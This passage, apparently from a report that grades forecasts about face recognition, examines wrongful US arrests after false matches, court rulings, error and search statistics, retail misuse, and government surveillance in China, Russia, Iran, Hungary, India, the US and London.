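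Timesheets showed that Richardson had been at work in North Carolina, nearly 400 miles away. According to Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him*, he had spent 33 days in jail in Charlotte and about 50 more in Jacksonville. His family had also lost its home. Two witnesses who had seen the seller for that long would normally be strong evidence, but the same resemblance would have misled both of them, even if they reached their decisions separately. A third or fourth witness would probably have made the same mistake.

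Mistaken eyewitnesses put innocent people in prison long before face recognition existed, and they contributed to well over half of the American convictions that DNA evidence has overturned. Face searches make the problem worse because they can find the innocent person in a state who looks most like the culprit. An innocent suspect found through tips would usually look much less like the culprit.

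### How well people check faces

Even without a lineup, somebody has to choose from the candidate list. When Michigan State Police searched for the man who had stolen watches from a Detroit shop in 2018, the software returned 243 faces, and Robert Williams's old driver licence photograph was ninth. An analyst chose his photograph over the eight ranked above it. A security contractor who had watched the footage, but had not been in the shop, then picked him from a lineup. Police arrested him in January 2020 in front of his family. When he held the picture of the thief next to his own face, one of the detectives said, "I guess the computer got it wrong," although the analyst and the contractor had chosen him.

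The psychologist David White and colleagues had tested this task in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015). They used a system that screens passport applications for fraud by showing its operator the stored faces most similar to the applicant's. Participants had to decide whether any of the faces was the applicant's and, if so, which one. Students got more than half of their decisions about adults wrong, and passport officers who used the system every day did no better. Specialist facial examiners, who had much more training, did better by about 20 percentage points. Their error rate was still around 30 per cent, the same figure that Dillon's lawyers give for professionals on simulated searches.

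That experiment measured how well people compare faces when they have no other information. Officers usually know what the software concluded, and this also affects their judgement. In 2020 John Howard and colleagues, who test identity technology for the US Department of Homeland Security, showed volunteers pairs of faces, some with a label stating that a computer or another person had already judged them to be the same or different. The labels shifted the volunteers' judgements towards the earlier decision. Detectives may respond differently from volunteers in a laboratory, but they have more reason to want a match.

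In the known cases, police could often have spotted the error easily by looking at something other than the face. Yu and Wessler list some of the discrepancies. Michael Oliver had full sleeves of tattoos that the culprit lacked. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant, and Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man New York police wanted. Police in New Jersey arrested Nijeer Parks without waiting for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to somebody else. In Angela Lipps's case, according to her lawsuit as summarised in TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026), police in West Fargo considered the face search too weak to support charges, but a detective in neighbouring Fargo went ahead. If that is right, human review worked in West Fargo but failed in Fargo, where the police had no policy or training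 on face recognition.

Jacksonville Beach's policy described search results as "strictly investigative leads", but according to Dillon's lawyers it didn't tell officers what they had to do to confirm a lead before asking for a warrant. In ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026), the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office denies that it failed to train officers, says that results are "never 'matches'", and blames the Jacksonville Beach officer who treated a search result as grounds for an arrest. The sheriff's office relied on the officer to investigate, the officer relied on a witness, and the judge who signed the warrant relied on the officer's account.

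### The known cases

The table lists 19 people who are publicly known to have been arrested by American police after face recognition misidentified them, or who claim this in a lawsuit. Fifteen of them are on the ACLU's list. The "Public by" column gives the date of the first known report or, if that is uncertain, a date by which the case was public.

| Arrested | Person | Police who sought the arrest | Public by | On the ACLU's list |
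|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | Nijeer Parks | Woodbridge, New Jersey | December 2020 | Yes |
| July 2019 | Michael Oliver | Detroit, Michigan | July 2020 | Yes |
| January 2020 | Robert Williams | Detroit, Michigan | June 2020 | Yes |
| June 2021 | Kimberlee Williams | Three Maryland counties | April 2026 | Yes |
| August 2021 | Christopher Gatlin | St Louis, Missouri | January 2025 | Yes |
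| March 2022 | Alonzo Sawyer | Maryland transit police | February 2023 | Yes |
| November 2022 | Randal Quran Reid | Jefferson Parish, Louisiana | January 2023 | Yes |
| February 2023 | Porcha Woodruff | Detroit, Michigan | August 2023 | Yes |
| September 2023 | Jason Killinger | Reno, Nevada | April 2026 | Yes |
| October 2023 | Harvey Murphy | Houston, Texas | January 2024 | No |
| 2024 | Alain Vizcay Osorio | Florence, Kentucky | 2026 | No |
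| July 2024 | Jason Vernau | Miami, Florida | January 2025 | No |
| August 2024 | Robert Dillon | Jacksonville Beach, Florida | July 2025 | Yes |
| October 2024 | Javier Lorenzano-Nunez | Phoenix, Arizona | January 2026 | Yes |
| April 2025 | Trevis Williams | New York City | August 2025 | Yes |
| July 2025 | Angela Lipps | Fargo, North Dakota | March 2026 | Yes |
| August 2025 | Beau Burgess | Orlando, Florida | February 2026 | Yes |
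| By May 2026 | Jalil Richardson | Jacksonville, Florida | June 2026 | Added June 2026 |
| By September 2026 | "Nick", 38 | Jacksonville, Florida | September 2026 | No |

Published counts are lower and disagree with each other. The Washington Post counted at least eight in January 2025. The Federation of American Scientists gave at least nine in March 2026, and a month later the ACLU named fourteen. Kimberlee Williams was the only new name in April, and police had arrested her almost five years earlier, so the higher count did not reflect a sudden rise in arrests. Some reporters in June called Dillon the fifteenth, although he was already on the April list. They probably misread the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), which described him as "one of 15 known people". The new name since April was Richardson, whom a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation had just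 called at least the fourteenth.

Compilers also disagree about which cases belong. The Post's investigation included Jason Vernau, whom Miami police jailed for three days over a cheque fraud, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 896*, but the ACLU's list doesn't. The ACLU also leaves out Harvey Murphy, whose lawsuit blames a face search by retailers. The retailers' role doesn't seem to explain his absence, because the ACLU does count Jason Killinger, whom Reno police arrested after a casino's own system matched his face, as Burt (2026) reported in *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR*. The ACLU and the Innocence Project have since taken up Killinger's cause.

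The ACLU's June total does not include two more recent cases. One is Osorio's in Kentucky. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes the other, the arrest of a man identified only as Nick. He is the third person known to have been wrongly pursued with the help of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, after Dillon and Richardson. In June the local prosecutor's office had told Action News Jax that it knew of two such cases.

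For the 13 people whose dates of arrest and first report are both known to the month, the median delay between the two was 11 months, and for Kimberlee Williams it was 58. The median understates the usual delay because it leaves out cases that have not yet been reported. Most people wrongly arrested in 2026 will therefore probably not appear on any list until 2027 or later.

### What the courts have decided

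Osorio's lawsuit produced the most important ruling so far. Police in Florence arrested him in 2024 over a fraudulent cheque, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. Osorio accuses detective Ryan Kilmer of relying on face recognition alone, against department policy. In November 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), he wrote that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also refused, for now, to grant the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they broke clearly established law.

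At this stage of a lawsuit, a judge asks whether the plaintiff's claims would amount to a violation if true. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and a jury may believe him. The ruling also depends on the word "uncorroborated". Porcha Woodruff lost her suit against a Detroit detective when the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan granted the detective summary judgment after a hearing in April 2025 (*Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*). A witness had picked Woodruff out of a photo lineup. If courts accept a lineup as corroboration, the Kentucky ruling will protect people like Kimberlee Williams, whom no witness identified, but do little for Richardson or Dillon.

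### How many searches, and how many mistakes

Nineteen known wrongful arrests in almost eight years is tiny compared with the number of searches. Florida's system alone handles more than 8,000 a month. GAO reported in 2023 that federal law enforcement agencies had run about 63,000 searches on commercial and non-profit services between October 2019 and March 2022, about 60,000 of them before the agencies required any training. Clearview's chief executive said American police had run nearly a million searches on its system by early 2023, and two million in a single year by 2024. These are the company's own figures, and high numbers help it sell the product. If they are accurate, there has been fewer than one known wrongful arrest for every 100,000 searches.

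Wrongful arrests are better measured against arrests than against searches, because most searches lead to no arrest. New York's police commissioner wrote in 2019 that detectives had made 7,024 requests for face searches in the previous year, which produced 1,851 possible matches and 998 arrests. If one in a hundred of those arrests was a mistake, the city would have had about ten wrongful arrests that year. Only one is publicly known in the city since then, that of Trevis Williams in 2025. Either New York's detectives are extremely careful or most of their wrongful arrests never become public.

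Some wrongful arrests may have gone unreported because the people arrested didn't know that police had used facial recognition. In 2024 The Washington Post reported that Miami police had run about 2,500 searches, leading to 186 arrests and more than 50 convictions, and had told only one in 16 of the people arrested that they had used the software. Elsewhere, officers wrote that they had found a suspect "through investigative means".

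If the police everywhere were as secretive as Miami's, and if innocent people were as unlikely as guilty ones to find out that facial recognition was used, the 19 known cases would suggest about 300 in all. The second assumption is surely too pessimistic, since an innocent person has more reason to ask how the police got his name. But some people who find out never go public, and people without evidence like Richardson's timesheets, Lipps's bank records or Kimberlee Williams's location tags may never clear themselves. The figure of 300 is a very rough guess, but it's more reasonable than treating 19 as the total.

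The lists also leave out people who were convicted. In 2015 Jacksonville detectives ran a poor photograph of a man who had sold $50 worth of crack cocaine through facial recognition software. The software gave Willie Allen Lynch a low score as a match, but an analyst sent officers his name and criminal history, and a jury found him guilty. Lynch has always maintained that the match was false. He asked for more information about the search, including the other faces it had returned, but the courts refused. He may well be guilty, but if he isn't, the lists are missing a wrongful arrest.

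### The case for the tool

Police who defend face recognition can point to cases it helped to solve. The New York Police Department says its possible matches in 2019 included leads in 68 murders, 66 rapes and 386 robberies, but it didn't publish how many of these led to convictions. The Federation of American Scientists cites 68 trafficking suspects whom the FBI identified or arrested in 2023 while working with the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which uses face recognition to find victims. It also cites almost 3,000 missing children whom police in New Delhi identified.

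Face searches can also clear people. In Florida, Andrew Conlyn was charged with vehicular homicide because prosecutors believed he had been driving in a crash that killed his friend. A passer-by had pulled him from the passenger seat, but nobody knew the man's name. In 2022 Conlyn's lawyer used Clearview to identify the man from police video, found him, and got the charge dropped.

A fair assessment would compare the software with what detectives would otherwise have done, including circulating the same bad picture and asking whether anybody recognised the person. People make mistakes that way too, and nobody has measured how often. This is the best argument for the police, but it applies only to searches that officers follow up properly, and almost all the court cases involve officers who didn't.

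Statistical studies of cities have reached mixed conclusions. Thaddeus Johnson, Natasha Johnson and colleagues found in 2022 that gaps between Black and white arrest rates were wider where police departments used face recognition. The study compared total arrests, most of which did not involve a face search, and departments that buy the software may differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. In 2024 several of the same researchers followed 268 cities from 1997 to 2020 and found that violent crime and homicide fell after police adopted the technology, while the racial gap in arrests for violent offences did not widen. Both findings can be true if the gap comes from less serious crimes, where officers have more choice about whom to pursue. Neither study can show how many arrests were wrongful.

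The first seven people on the ACLU's list of wrongful arrests whose cases became public were all Black. That fits the higher false match rates that many programs have for Black faces, though it also reflects whom the police search for and whose mugshots they hold. Several people on the list whose cases became public later, including Lipps, Dillon and Kimberlee Williams, are white.

### False accusations in shops

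Shops act on matches without a warrant and usually without a trained officer. Between 2012 and 2020 the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to warn staff about suspected shoplifters. The FTC took action against the company in December 2023, finding that during one five-day period the system had raised more than 900 alerts for the same person's picture. The alerts came from over 130 stores, from New York to Seattle, which is more than one person could have visited in that time. Rite Aid had filled its watch list with poor pictures from security cameras and phones, and had barely trained its staff.

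Rite Aid staff followed customers whom the company's face recognition system had wrongly flagged, told them to leave and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl. Most of the stores with the system were in neighbourhoods where most residents were not white, so even a system with equal error rates across racial groups would have led to more false accusations there. The Federal Trade Commission banned Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years.

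Many shops in Britain use Facewatch, a service that shares watch lists of suspected thieves among its customers. In 2024 the BBC reported that staff at a Home Bargains shop had called a teenager a thief, searched her bag and thrown her out because the system had mistaken her for somebody else. The following year Danielle Horan was told to leave two of the chain's shops in Manchester over about £10 worth of toilet roll. The cameras had recognised Horan correctly, but she had paid for the toilet roll and someone had put her on the list by mistake. A more accurate program would have helped the teenager, but it would have made every shop in the network more likely to turn Horan away.

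An arrest leaves a file that prosecutors and defence lawyers can examine, but a shopper who is told to leave may not know why, and the shop may keep no record. Rite Aid had not tracked how often its alerts were wrong, and even the FTC, which could demand the company's documents, could not say how many customers it had wrongly accused.

### Marks for forecast 5 and the human check in forecast 8

Forecast 5, that police would falsely identify innocent people, is partly borne out. Franken was right about the harm and about who would cause it. He gave no date or number, so the forecast can't be judged on timing or scale. But he imagined officers pointing face-recognising binoculars at passers-by, and in almost every known wrongful arrest a detective was investigating a real crime and had a picture of the culprit. A law that stopped officers from scanning crowds without suspicion would have prevented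 none of those arrests. Franken was also right in a way he didn't spell out, because once police could search licence photographs, anybody with a driving licence could become a suspect in a crime hundreds of miles away.

In forecast 8, Woodward wrongly expected officers to catch false matches. Officers must have rejected many bad candidates, and nobody records those. But he offered the human check as the reason not to worry about errors, and people failed at each stage of it: analysts choosing a face from the list, detectives comparing photographs, witnesses looking at lineups and judges signing warrants. False matches did become rarer, so the forecast is partly borne out.

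In most of the known cases, the police settled on one person and stopped looking. None of the ten forecasters predicted this failure. Jennifer Lynch came closest in 2012, when she warned that a list of candidates would not protect the innocent because the police might bring in everyone on it. She expected officers to doubt the list and question too many people.

*The Perpetual Line-Up*, a 2016 report by Georgetown University's Center on Privacy & Technology, gave the specific warning more than two years before Nijeer Parks was arrested. It cited White's experiment and told police that reviewers without specialised training would choose wrongly about half the time. White's team had found this by testing the people who used the software, which anyone could have done in 2001.

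## Surveillance by governments: leaked documents, official figures and statistical studies

People whom a government watches because of their politics or religion can rarely make it hand over emails, the way an American suing the police over a wrongful arrest can. The evidence on forecasts 3, 4 and 10 therefore comes mostly from leaks, a few court cases and whatever officials choose to publish. Leaked documents describe what a system is for but seldom how often anyone used it. Official figures do count uses, but officials decide which uses to include.

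### The police platform in Xinjiang

Since late 2016 the Chinese authorities have held up to a million Uyghurs and other Muslims in "political education" camps in Xinjiang, a region in north-west China. Police there rely on a central computer system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which gathers data about residents and flags people for officials to investigate. In early 2018 the campaign group Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app that connects officials to the platform, and then hired a Berlin security company to reverse engineer it. *China's Algorithms of Repression*, the group's 2019 report, describes the findings.

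Officials used the app to record a resident's height, blood type, car and political affiliation, and whether the person used any of 51 "suspicious" internet tools, including WhatsApp. The platform then assigned officers "investigative missions", such as questioning someone who had used more electricity than normal or left home without police permission. Many of the rules seem to have been simple. For example, if the driver of a car wasn't its registered owner, the police had to find out why.

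Face recognition played a minor part in the app. Officers could check that a person's face matched an identity card, or that two documents showed the same person. Some of the cameras and checkpoints that fed the platform recognised faces too. But the platform also tracked people through their phones, identity cards and vehicles, and the authorities had sent 200,000 officials to visit homes and record what they learned. Some of them regularly stayed with Muslim families and could learn without a camera whether the family prayed.

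The researchers had no password, so they could study the app's screens and source code but none of the data. Two leaks fill part of that gap. In November 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published secret bulletins from Xinjiang. According to one, the platform had flagged 24,412 people in the south of the region in one week of June 2017, and officials had sent 15,683 of them to the camps. Earlier in 2019 Victor Gevers, a Dutch security researcher, had found that SenseNets, a face recognition company in Shenzhen, had left a database open on the internet. It held the identity numbers, addresses and photographs of more than 2.5 million people, along with about 6.7 million places where the system had recorded them within 24 hours. Some of the places had labels such as "mosque" or "hotel". This resembled the tracking of one man that Woodward had imagined, but it covered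 millions of people.

Other documents concern software that identifies Uyghurs by their faces. The New York Times reported in April 2019 that police in Sanmenxia, a city far from Xinjiang, had used such software 500,000 times in a month to check whether residents were Uyghurs. In December 2020 the trade publication IPVM found a 2018 test report on the website of the telecoms company Huawei. Huawei had tested face recognition software from another Chinese firm, Megvii, and recorded that a "Uyghur alarm" had passed. Huawei said this was only a test, and Megvii said it did not design its products to label ethnic groups. The test report shows only that engineers had built the function and checked that it worked, so the Sanmenxia count is the more important evidence. None of the ten forecasts included this use, and Woodward had hoped that software would ignore race.

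The Chinese government says it is fighting terrorism, separatism and extremism. Xinjiang had suffered attacks, including a 2014 market bombing in Urumqi that killed dozens of people. In March 2019 the government said it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in the region since 2014, a figure outsiders can't check. Human Rights Watch found that many, perhaps most, of the behaviours the platform treats as suspicious have no clear connection with terrorism.

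### Protesters in the Moscow metro

Face recognition played a larger part in a case in Moscow. On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist whom police had arrested for repeated protests. According to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), officers from an anti-extremism unit found pictures of the ride on Telegram, a messaging service. The pictures did not name Glukhin, but the police identified him within two days and found his address. A week after the ride they arrested him at a metro station and, he says, told him that the metro's cameras had recognised him. A court fined him 20,000 roubles (about €283) for not notifying the authorities. A lone protester in Russia needs no permission, but must give notice if he uses a "quickly (de)assembled object", and the court decided that the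 cardboard figure was one.

Glukhin couldn't prove that the police had used face recognition, because Russian law did not require them to keep a record of it. The judges inferred that they had, because the police had identified a stranger from a few pictures within two days and never explained how. The Russian government also did not deny the claim, and in its defence it cited the decree under which the metro had installed its cameras. The court held that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and to freedom of expression. The finding is strong but narrow, since it concerns one man. In September 2022, before the ruling, Russia left the convention that bound it to the court.

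The judgment quotes evidence on scale from OVD-Info, a Russian group that monitors political arrests. OVD-Info counted 219 people whom police detained after a protest in 2018, when such arrests were still isolated. They became common in 2020, by which time all of the city's 175,000 cameras had live face recognition. Police took people from their workplaces, university classes and railway platforms. In their reports, police wrote only that an officer had "identified" the person, so OVD-Info, like the judges, had to infer the method. In 2023 Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Russian court cases and concluded that the cameras had played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters.

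Before face recognition, police who wanted to punish a demonstrator usually had to catch him at the demonstration or already know his name, though informers and social media could supply some names. A government with face recognition can let a crowd go home and detain its members one at a time over the following months, and people who have seen this happen have a reason to stay away from the next march. The software harmed Glukhin by identifying him correctly, so a more accurate system would not have helped him.

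The Russian government argued that the police were investigating an offence and had acted within the law. The judges accepted that fighting serious crime depends heavily on modern identification techniques, but they objected that Russian law allowed facial recognition for any offence, however small, and set no rules on whom the police could target. By 2023 Moscow officials were saying they would also use the cameras to find men avoiding conscription.

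### What laws and official statements show

In early September 2022 the head of Iran's office for promoting virtue said the government would use face recognition on public transport to find women who broke the dress code. Later that month Mahsa Amini died after the morality police arrested her over her headscarf, and protests spread across the country. In April 2023 the police announced that cameras would identify unveiled women, saying this would avoid confrontations in the street. By June, according to a police spokesman, they had sent almost a million warnings by text message, confiscated 2,000 cars and referred more than 4,000 repeat offenders to the courts.

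The warnings in these figures concerned women in cars, and the police can trace a car's owner from its number plate, so the figures don't prove that face recognition was used on a huge scale. United Nations investigators reported in March 2025 that the authorities had installed face recognition at the entrance to a Tehran university to check women's dress. They also described Nazer, an app that police and approved members of the public use to report cars with unveiled passengers. Iran has certainly used cameras to enforce the dress code, but there is much better public evidence that it used them to read number plates than to recognise faces.

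In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law that in effect banned the Budapest Pride march, which the government said would harm children. The law allowed police to use face recognition to identify people at banned gatherings and fine them up to 200,000 forints, about €500. Related changes let the police use the software for any minor offence. On 28 June at least 100,000 people marched anyway, and the police said in July that they would take no action against those who had attended. The law therefore shows what powers the government wanted more clearly than how it used them. It is impossible to tell whether the threat of fines kept anyone at home.

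India is a clearer case of function creep. Delhi's police acquired face recognition in 2018 to trace missing children, after a court pressed them to do more. In December 2019 the Indian Express reported that they had used it to screen the crowd at a rally held by the prime minister for faces taken from their footage of earlier protests. Three months later the home minister, Amit Shah, told parliament that software had identified more than 1,100 people involved in riots in the city, using photographs from voter and driving licence records. He was boasting about the result, so his statement is fairly reliable evidence that the purpose had changed, but not that the matches were accurate.

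### What the FBI could search

GAO auditors tested Jerome Pender's 2012 promise to the Senate that the FBI's system would search only mug shots. The FBI repeated the promise in 2014, when its director, James Comey, told Congress that the database would not include photographs of ordinary citizens. *Automatic Face Recognition and Surveillance* (Schneier, 2015) pointed out that the FBI's own documents indicated otherwise.

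GAO reported in May 2016 that the database held about 30 million photographs, most of them mug shots. The rest came with fingerprints taken for non-criminal purposes, such as job applications, and searches excluded them unless the person also had a criminal record. On this point Pender had been nearly right. But a separate FBI unit could also request searches of other agencies' photographs, including driving licences from 16 states and the State Department's passport and visa pictures. Altogether the unit had access to 411 million photographs. It had begun these searches in August 2011, eleven months before Pender testified, and by the end of 2015 it had searched licence photographs more than 36,000 times. By 2019 it had access to 641 million photographs.

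Pender's answer covered only one database, but the senators could easily have taken it as a promise about the whole FBI. He had also offered audits as a safeguard. GAO found that nearly four years after the hearing the FBI had still not completed an audit of how officers used face searches.

The wider searches have found people whom nearly everybody would want found. In 2014 an American official testing software for detecting passport fraud ran some FBI wanted posters through it. One matched the passport photograph of Neil Stammer, who was accused of child sexual abuse, had been on the run for 14 years and was living in Nepal under another name. A search limited to mug shots would have missed his false passport.

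Pender had also said that an officer could not use a trivial offence as a pretext for identifying protesters. In 2021 GAO asked 42 federal agencies about their use of the technology. Six, including the FBI, had used it on pictures from the unrest and protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd in May 2020. All six said they were looking for people suspected of crimes. Three agencies had used it after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, which many people who object to its use on the 2020 pictures probably approve of. The survey relied on what agencies reported about themselves, and 13 of the 14 that used systems belonging to states or companies did not keep track of which ones their staff used.

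The clearest American example of what Senator Franken feared came from local police. In 2016 the ACLU's branch in northern California obtained a marketing document from Geofeedia, which monitored social media for the police. According to the document, during the 2015 protests in Baltimore over the death of Freddie Gray, a Black man injured in police custody, officers ran pictures from social media through face recognition, found people with outstanding warrants and arrested them "directly from the crowd". Geofeedia was selling its services and may have exaggerated. But if the account is right, police used protesters' faces to choose whom to arrest, for offences unrelated to the protest. Maryland was one of the three states in the FBI's pilot, though the document does not link these searches to the FBI.

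### New Orleans

American police mostly use face recognition to search stored images, and until recently its live use in the street seemed to have ended with the trials of the early 2000s. In May 2025 the Washington Post revealed that New Orleans police had been receiving live alerts for two years. Project NOLA, a private non-profit, ran more than 200 cameras and sent a message to officers' phones when a camera matched somebody to the organisation's watch list. The Post counted at least 34 arrests involving the alerts. A 2022 city ordinance allowed face recognition only to find particular suspects in serious crimes, and required trained examiners to check the results. Many officers did not mention the alerts in their reports.

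The police superintendent had stopped the automatic alerts that April while the department reviewed them. A few weeks later, ten men escaped from the city's jail, and Project NOLA's cameras helped the police find some of them. New Orleans closely fits the ACLU's 2002 warning about small local decisions, except that the police didn't buy the cameras. A private group offered the police alerts, and officers accepted them without asking the council.

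### The immigration agencies' phone app

In 2025 agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP), both part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), began using an app called Mobile Fortify. An agent points a phone at somebody's face, and the app searches federal databases for the person's name and immigration record. Those databases hold more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). DHS had 130 million fingerprint-based records in 2012, when Jennifer Lynch warned the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee that the department was about to add face recognition.

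Much of the data comes from border controls. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet* reports that Congress authorised a system to record foreigners entering and leaving the country, and that the system went through years of pilots, rulemaking and privacy review. Agents can now search it on the street in Chicago. A department document quoted in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* allows agents to collect information "regardless of citizenship or immigration status". According to EPIC (2025), an American privacy group, nobody can opt out and the department keeps the data for 15 years, even for citizens.

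DHS says the app is a lawful way to check identity. It could also help an agent who has stopped a citizen by mistake find that out in seconds. But Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees DHS, said in 2025 that ICE officials had described a match as a "definitive" finding on a person's status and had told the committee that an officer could ignore a birth certificate that contradicted it.

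Illinois and Chicago said in a January 2026 lawsuit that agents had used the app more than 100,000 times. That winter the department sent thousands of agents to Minnesota, where the city of Minneapolis estimates that they made 4,000 arrests. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026), written by advocates for migrants, describes facial recognition as integral to the operation. It does not give the number of arrests that began with a scan, which the government has not published.

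Agents have also used the app on people who opposed or filmed them. Bloomberg News found that they had scanned American protesters. Legal observers in Minnesota and Illinois said agents had photographed them and their vehicles, according to Biometric Update's *ICE biometrics underpin broader surveillance network, report argues*. Fischler's (2026) *Suit alleges DHS targeted people observing and protesting immigration agents* describes a lawsuit whose plaintiffs say the department identified observers and then removed them from programs for faster airport security and border checks. This could happen because information ICE holds about a person can feed into border screening, as court records from a related dispute in Maine show (Kimery, 2026, *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*).

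The courts have not settled these allegations. Even if the retaliation happened, agents may not have needed face recognition. Many observers follow agents by car, and agents can get a name and address from a number plate. Face recognition matters more when the observer is on foot, because an agent could otherwise identify them only by asking, and an American who is merely watching can usually refuse to answer.

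Local police may soon have the same power. Cox (2026) reported in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that ICE planned to offer a face recognition app to potentially more than a thousand agencies. Two weeks later, Anderson (2026) reported in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* that some officers already had it. Larger databases also make leaks more harmful, as Woodward warned. In October 2026, the department's inspector general found that its airport security agency was not properly protecting passengers' face data, according to *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding* (Cope and Ladun, 2026).

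### London's published counts

The Metropolitan Police in London publishes more about live face recognition than any American force. Officers park a van with cameras in a busy street, put up signs and use a watch list drawn up for the day. Researchers from the University of Essex attended six of the early trials in 2018 and 2019 and could confirm that the system was right in only 8 of 42 matches.

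The Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition software has improved a great deal. Between September 2024 and September 2025 it scanned more than three million faces and produced 2,077 alerts, of which the force classed 10 as false. The force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests in the same period, over a quarter of them for offences involving violence against women and girls. South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition* gives figures for the calendar year 2025. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) describes a separate six-month trial in which police fixed cameras to street furniture in Croydon. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) gives the results of a trial by rail police.

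| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests | Arrests per 10,000 faces | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 10 | 962 | About 3 | Metropolitan Police |
| Metropolitan Police, calendar year 2025 | Over 3.5 million | 12 | 1,010 | About 3 | South East Londoner; false alerts from the force |
| Croydon fixed cameras, six months | Over 470,000 | Not given | 173 | About 4 | SC Media |
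| Rail police trial | Over 500,000 | 1 | None directly | 0 | Liang |

At Croydon's rate, the rail police would have made about 180 arrests. They made none and spent £320,000. The difference can't be explained from the counts alone, but each force chose its own watch lists and locations, and either choice could matter more than the software.

The Metropolitan Police prefers to divide false alerts by the number of faces scanned, which gives 0.0003 per cent. Dividing them by the number of alerts gives about one in 200, which is the rate an officer needs to know when approaching someone. Both rates are very low, and far lower than at Palm Beach airport in 2002. Neither includes missed matches, which nobody could count in London or Tampa.

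Eight of the ten people in the false alerts were Black. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that the force called this "a very small sample size" and said the imbalance was not statistically significant. The sample is small, but whether the imbalance is significant depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If it was a quarter, which is roughly the Black share of the population in Lewisham and higher than in London as a whole, eight or more out of ten would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times. The result would be unsurprising only if about half of the people scanned were Black. None of the ten was arrested.

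The counts don't show who is on the watch list or why. Fewer than half of the alerts led to an arrest, and Big Brother Watch complains in *The Met Police’s use of live facial recognition branded “chilling” by campaigners* that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. The police can answer that they also look for people who must obey court conditions. One of those arrested in Croydon was a registered sex offender, who received a two-year prison sentence. But a watch list of demonstrators would produce the same low error rate, so Moscow's police could publish a table that looked as good as London's.

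Metropolitan Police commissioner Mark Rowley argues that policing will fail unless it can keep pace with criminals' technology, according to Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026). After the force won a court case brought by critics in 2026, Rowley put total arrests from live facial recognition at more than 2,100 in the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*. Some of those arrested were wanted for rape. Nobody has measured how many of them officers would have caught anyway, or what spending the same money on detectives would have achieved.

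British police have expanded their searches of stored photographs with little publicity. Records that Big Brother Watch and Privacy International obtained in 2025 show that face searches of the national passport database rose from 2 in 2020 to 417 in 2023. Passport applicants had not agreed to these searches, and Parliament had not voted on them.

### Counting countries and protests

Individual cases can't show how widespread government use is or whether it reduces dissent. In 2019, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, found that 75 of 176 countries were using AI for surveillance, 64 of them with face recognition. By 2022, the number using face recognition had risen to 78. In the 2019 count, 51 per cent of advanced democracies used AI surveillance, compared with 37 per cent of the most closed autocracies, probably because rich countries can afford more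 technology. Feldstein relied on public sources, which miss secret systems. He also counted a system whether a government used it to find stolen cars or dissidents, so his index doesn't measure abuse.

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied unrest and government purchases of face recognition within China. They identified these purchases among almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and compared them with more than 9,000 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020, drawn from a database that extracts events from news reports. After unrest in an area, its public security agencies bought more face recognition.

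It is harder to tell whether the purchases then reduced unrest, because places that buy cameras are places that expect trouble. The economists used the weather, which police can't control, because people protest more on fine days. Suppose a dry spell normally brings two extra protests to each of two cities. If one city buys face recognition and a later dry spell brings only one extra protest there but still two in the other city, that difference is better evidence than a comparison of protest totals. In the real data, good weather did lead to less extra unrest in places that had bought more of the technology.

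Using the weather solves the problem of timing but doesn't account for every other difference between places. A police force that buys face recognition may also buy phone trackers or recruit informers. Local officials who tighten surveillance may also tighten censorship, so protests continue but fewer reach the news. After protests in Beijing in November 2022, police called people whose phones had been near the scene, including some who had covered their faces. The study is probably right that Chinese police buy face recognition to control unrest. Its evidence is weaker that face recognition, rather than everything the police bought around the same time, kept people from protesting.

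The same study found that firms produced about 49 per cent more software products in the two years after winning a government face recognition contract than before. Some firms then sold abroad. In a later paper, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman counted 201 Chinese export deals involving face recognition and 128 American ones, and found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. None of the ten forecasts covered exports.

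### Marks for forecasts 3, 4 and 10

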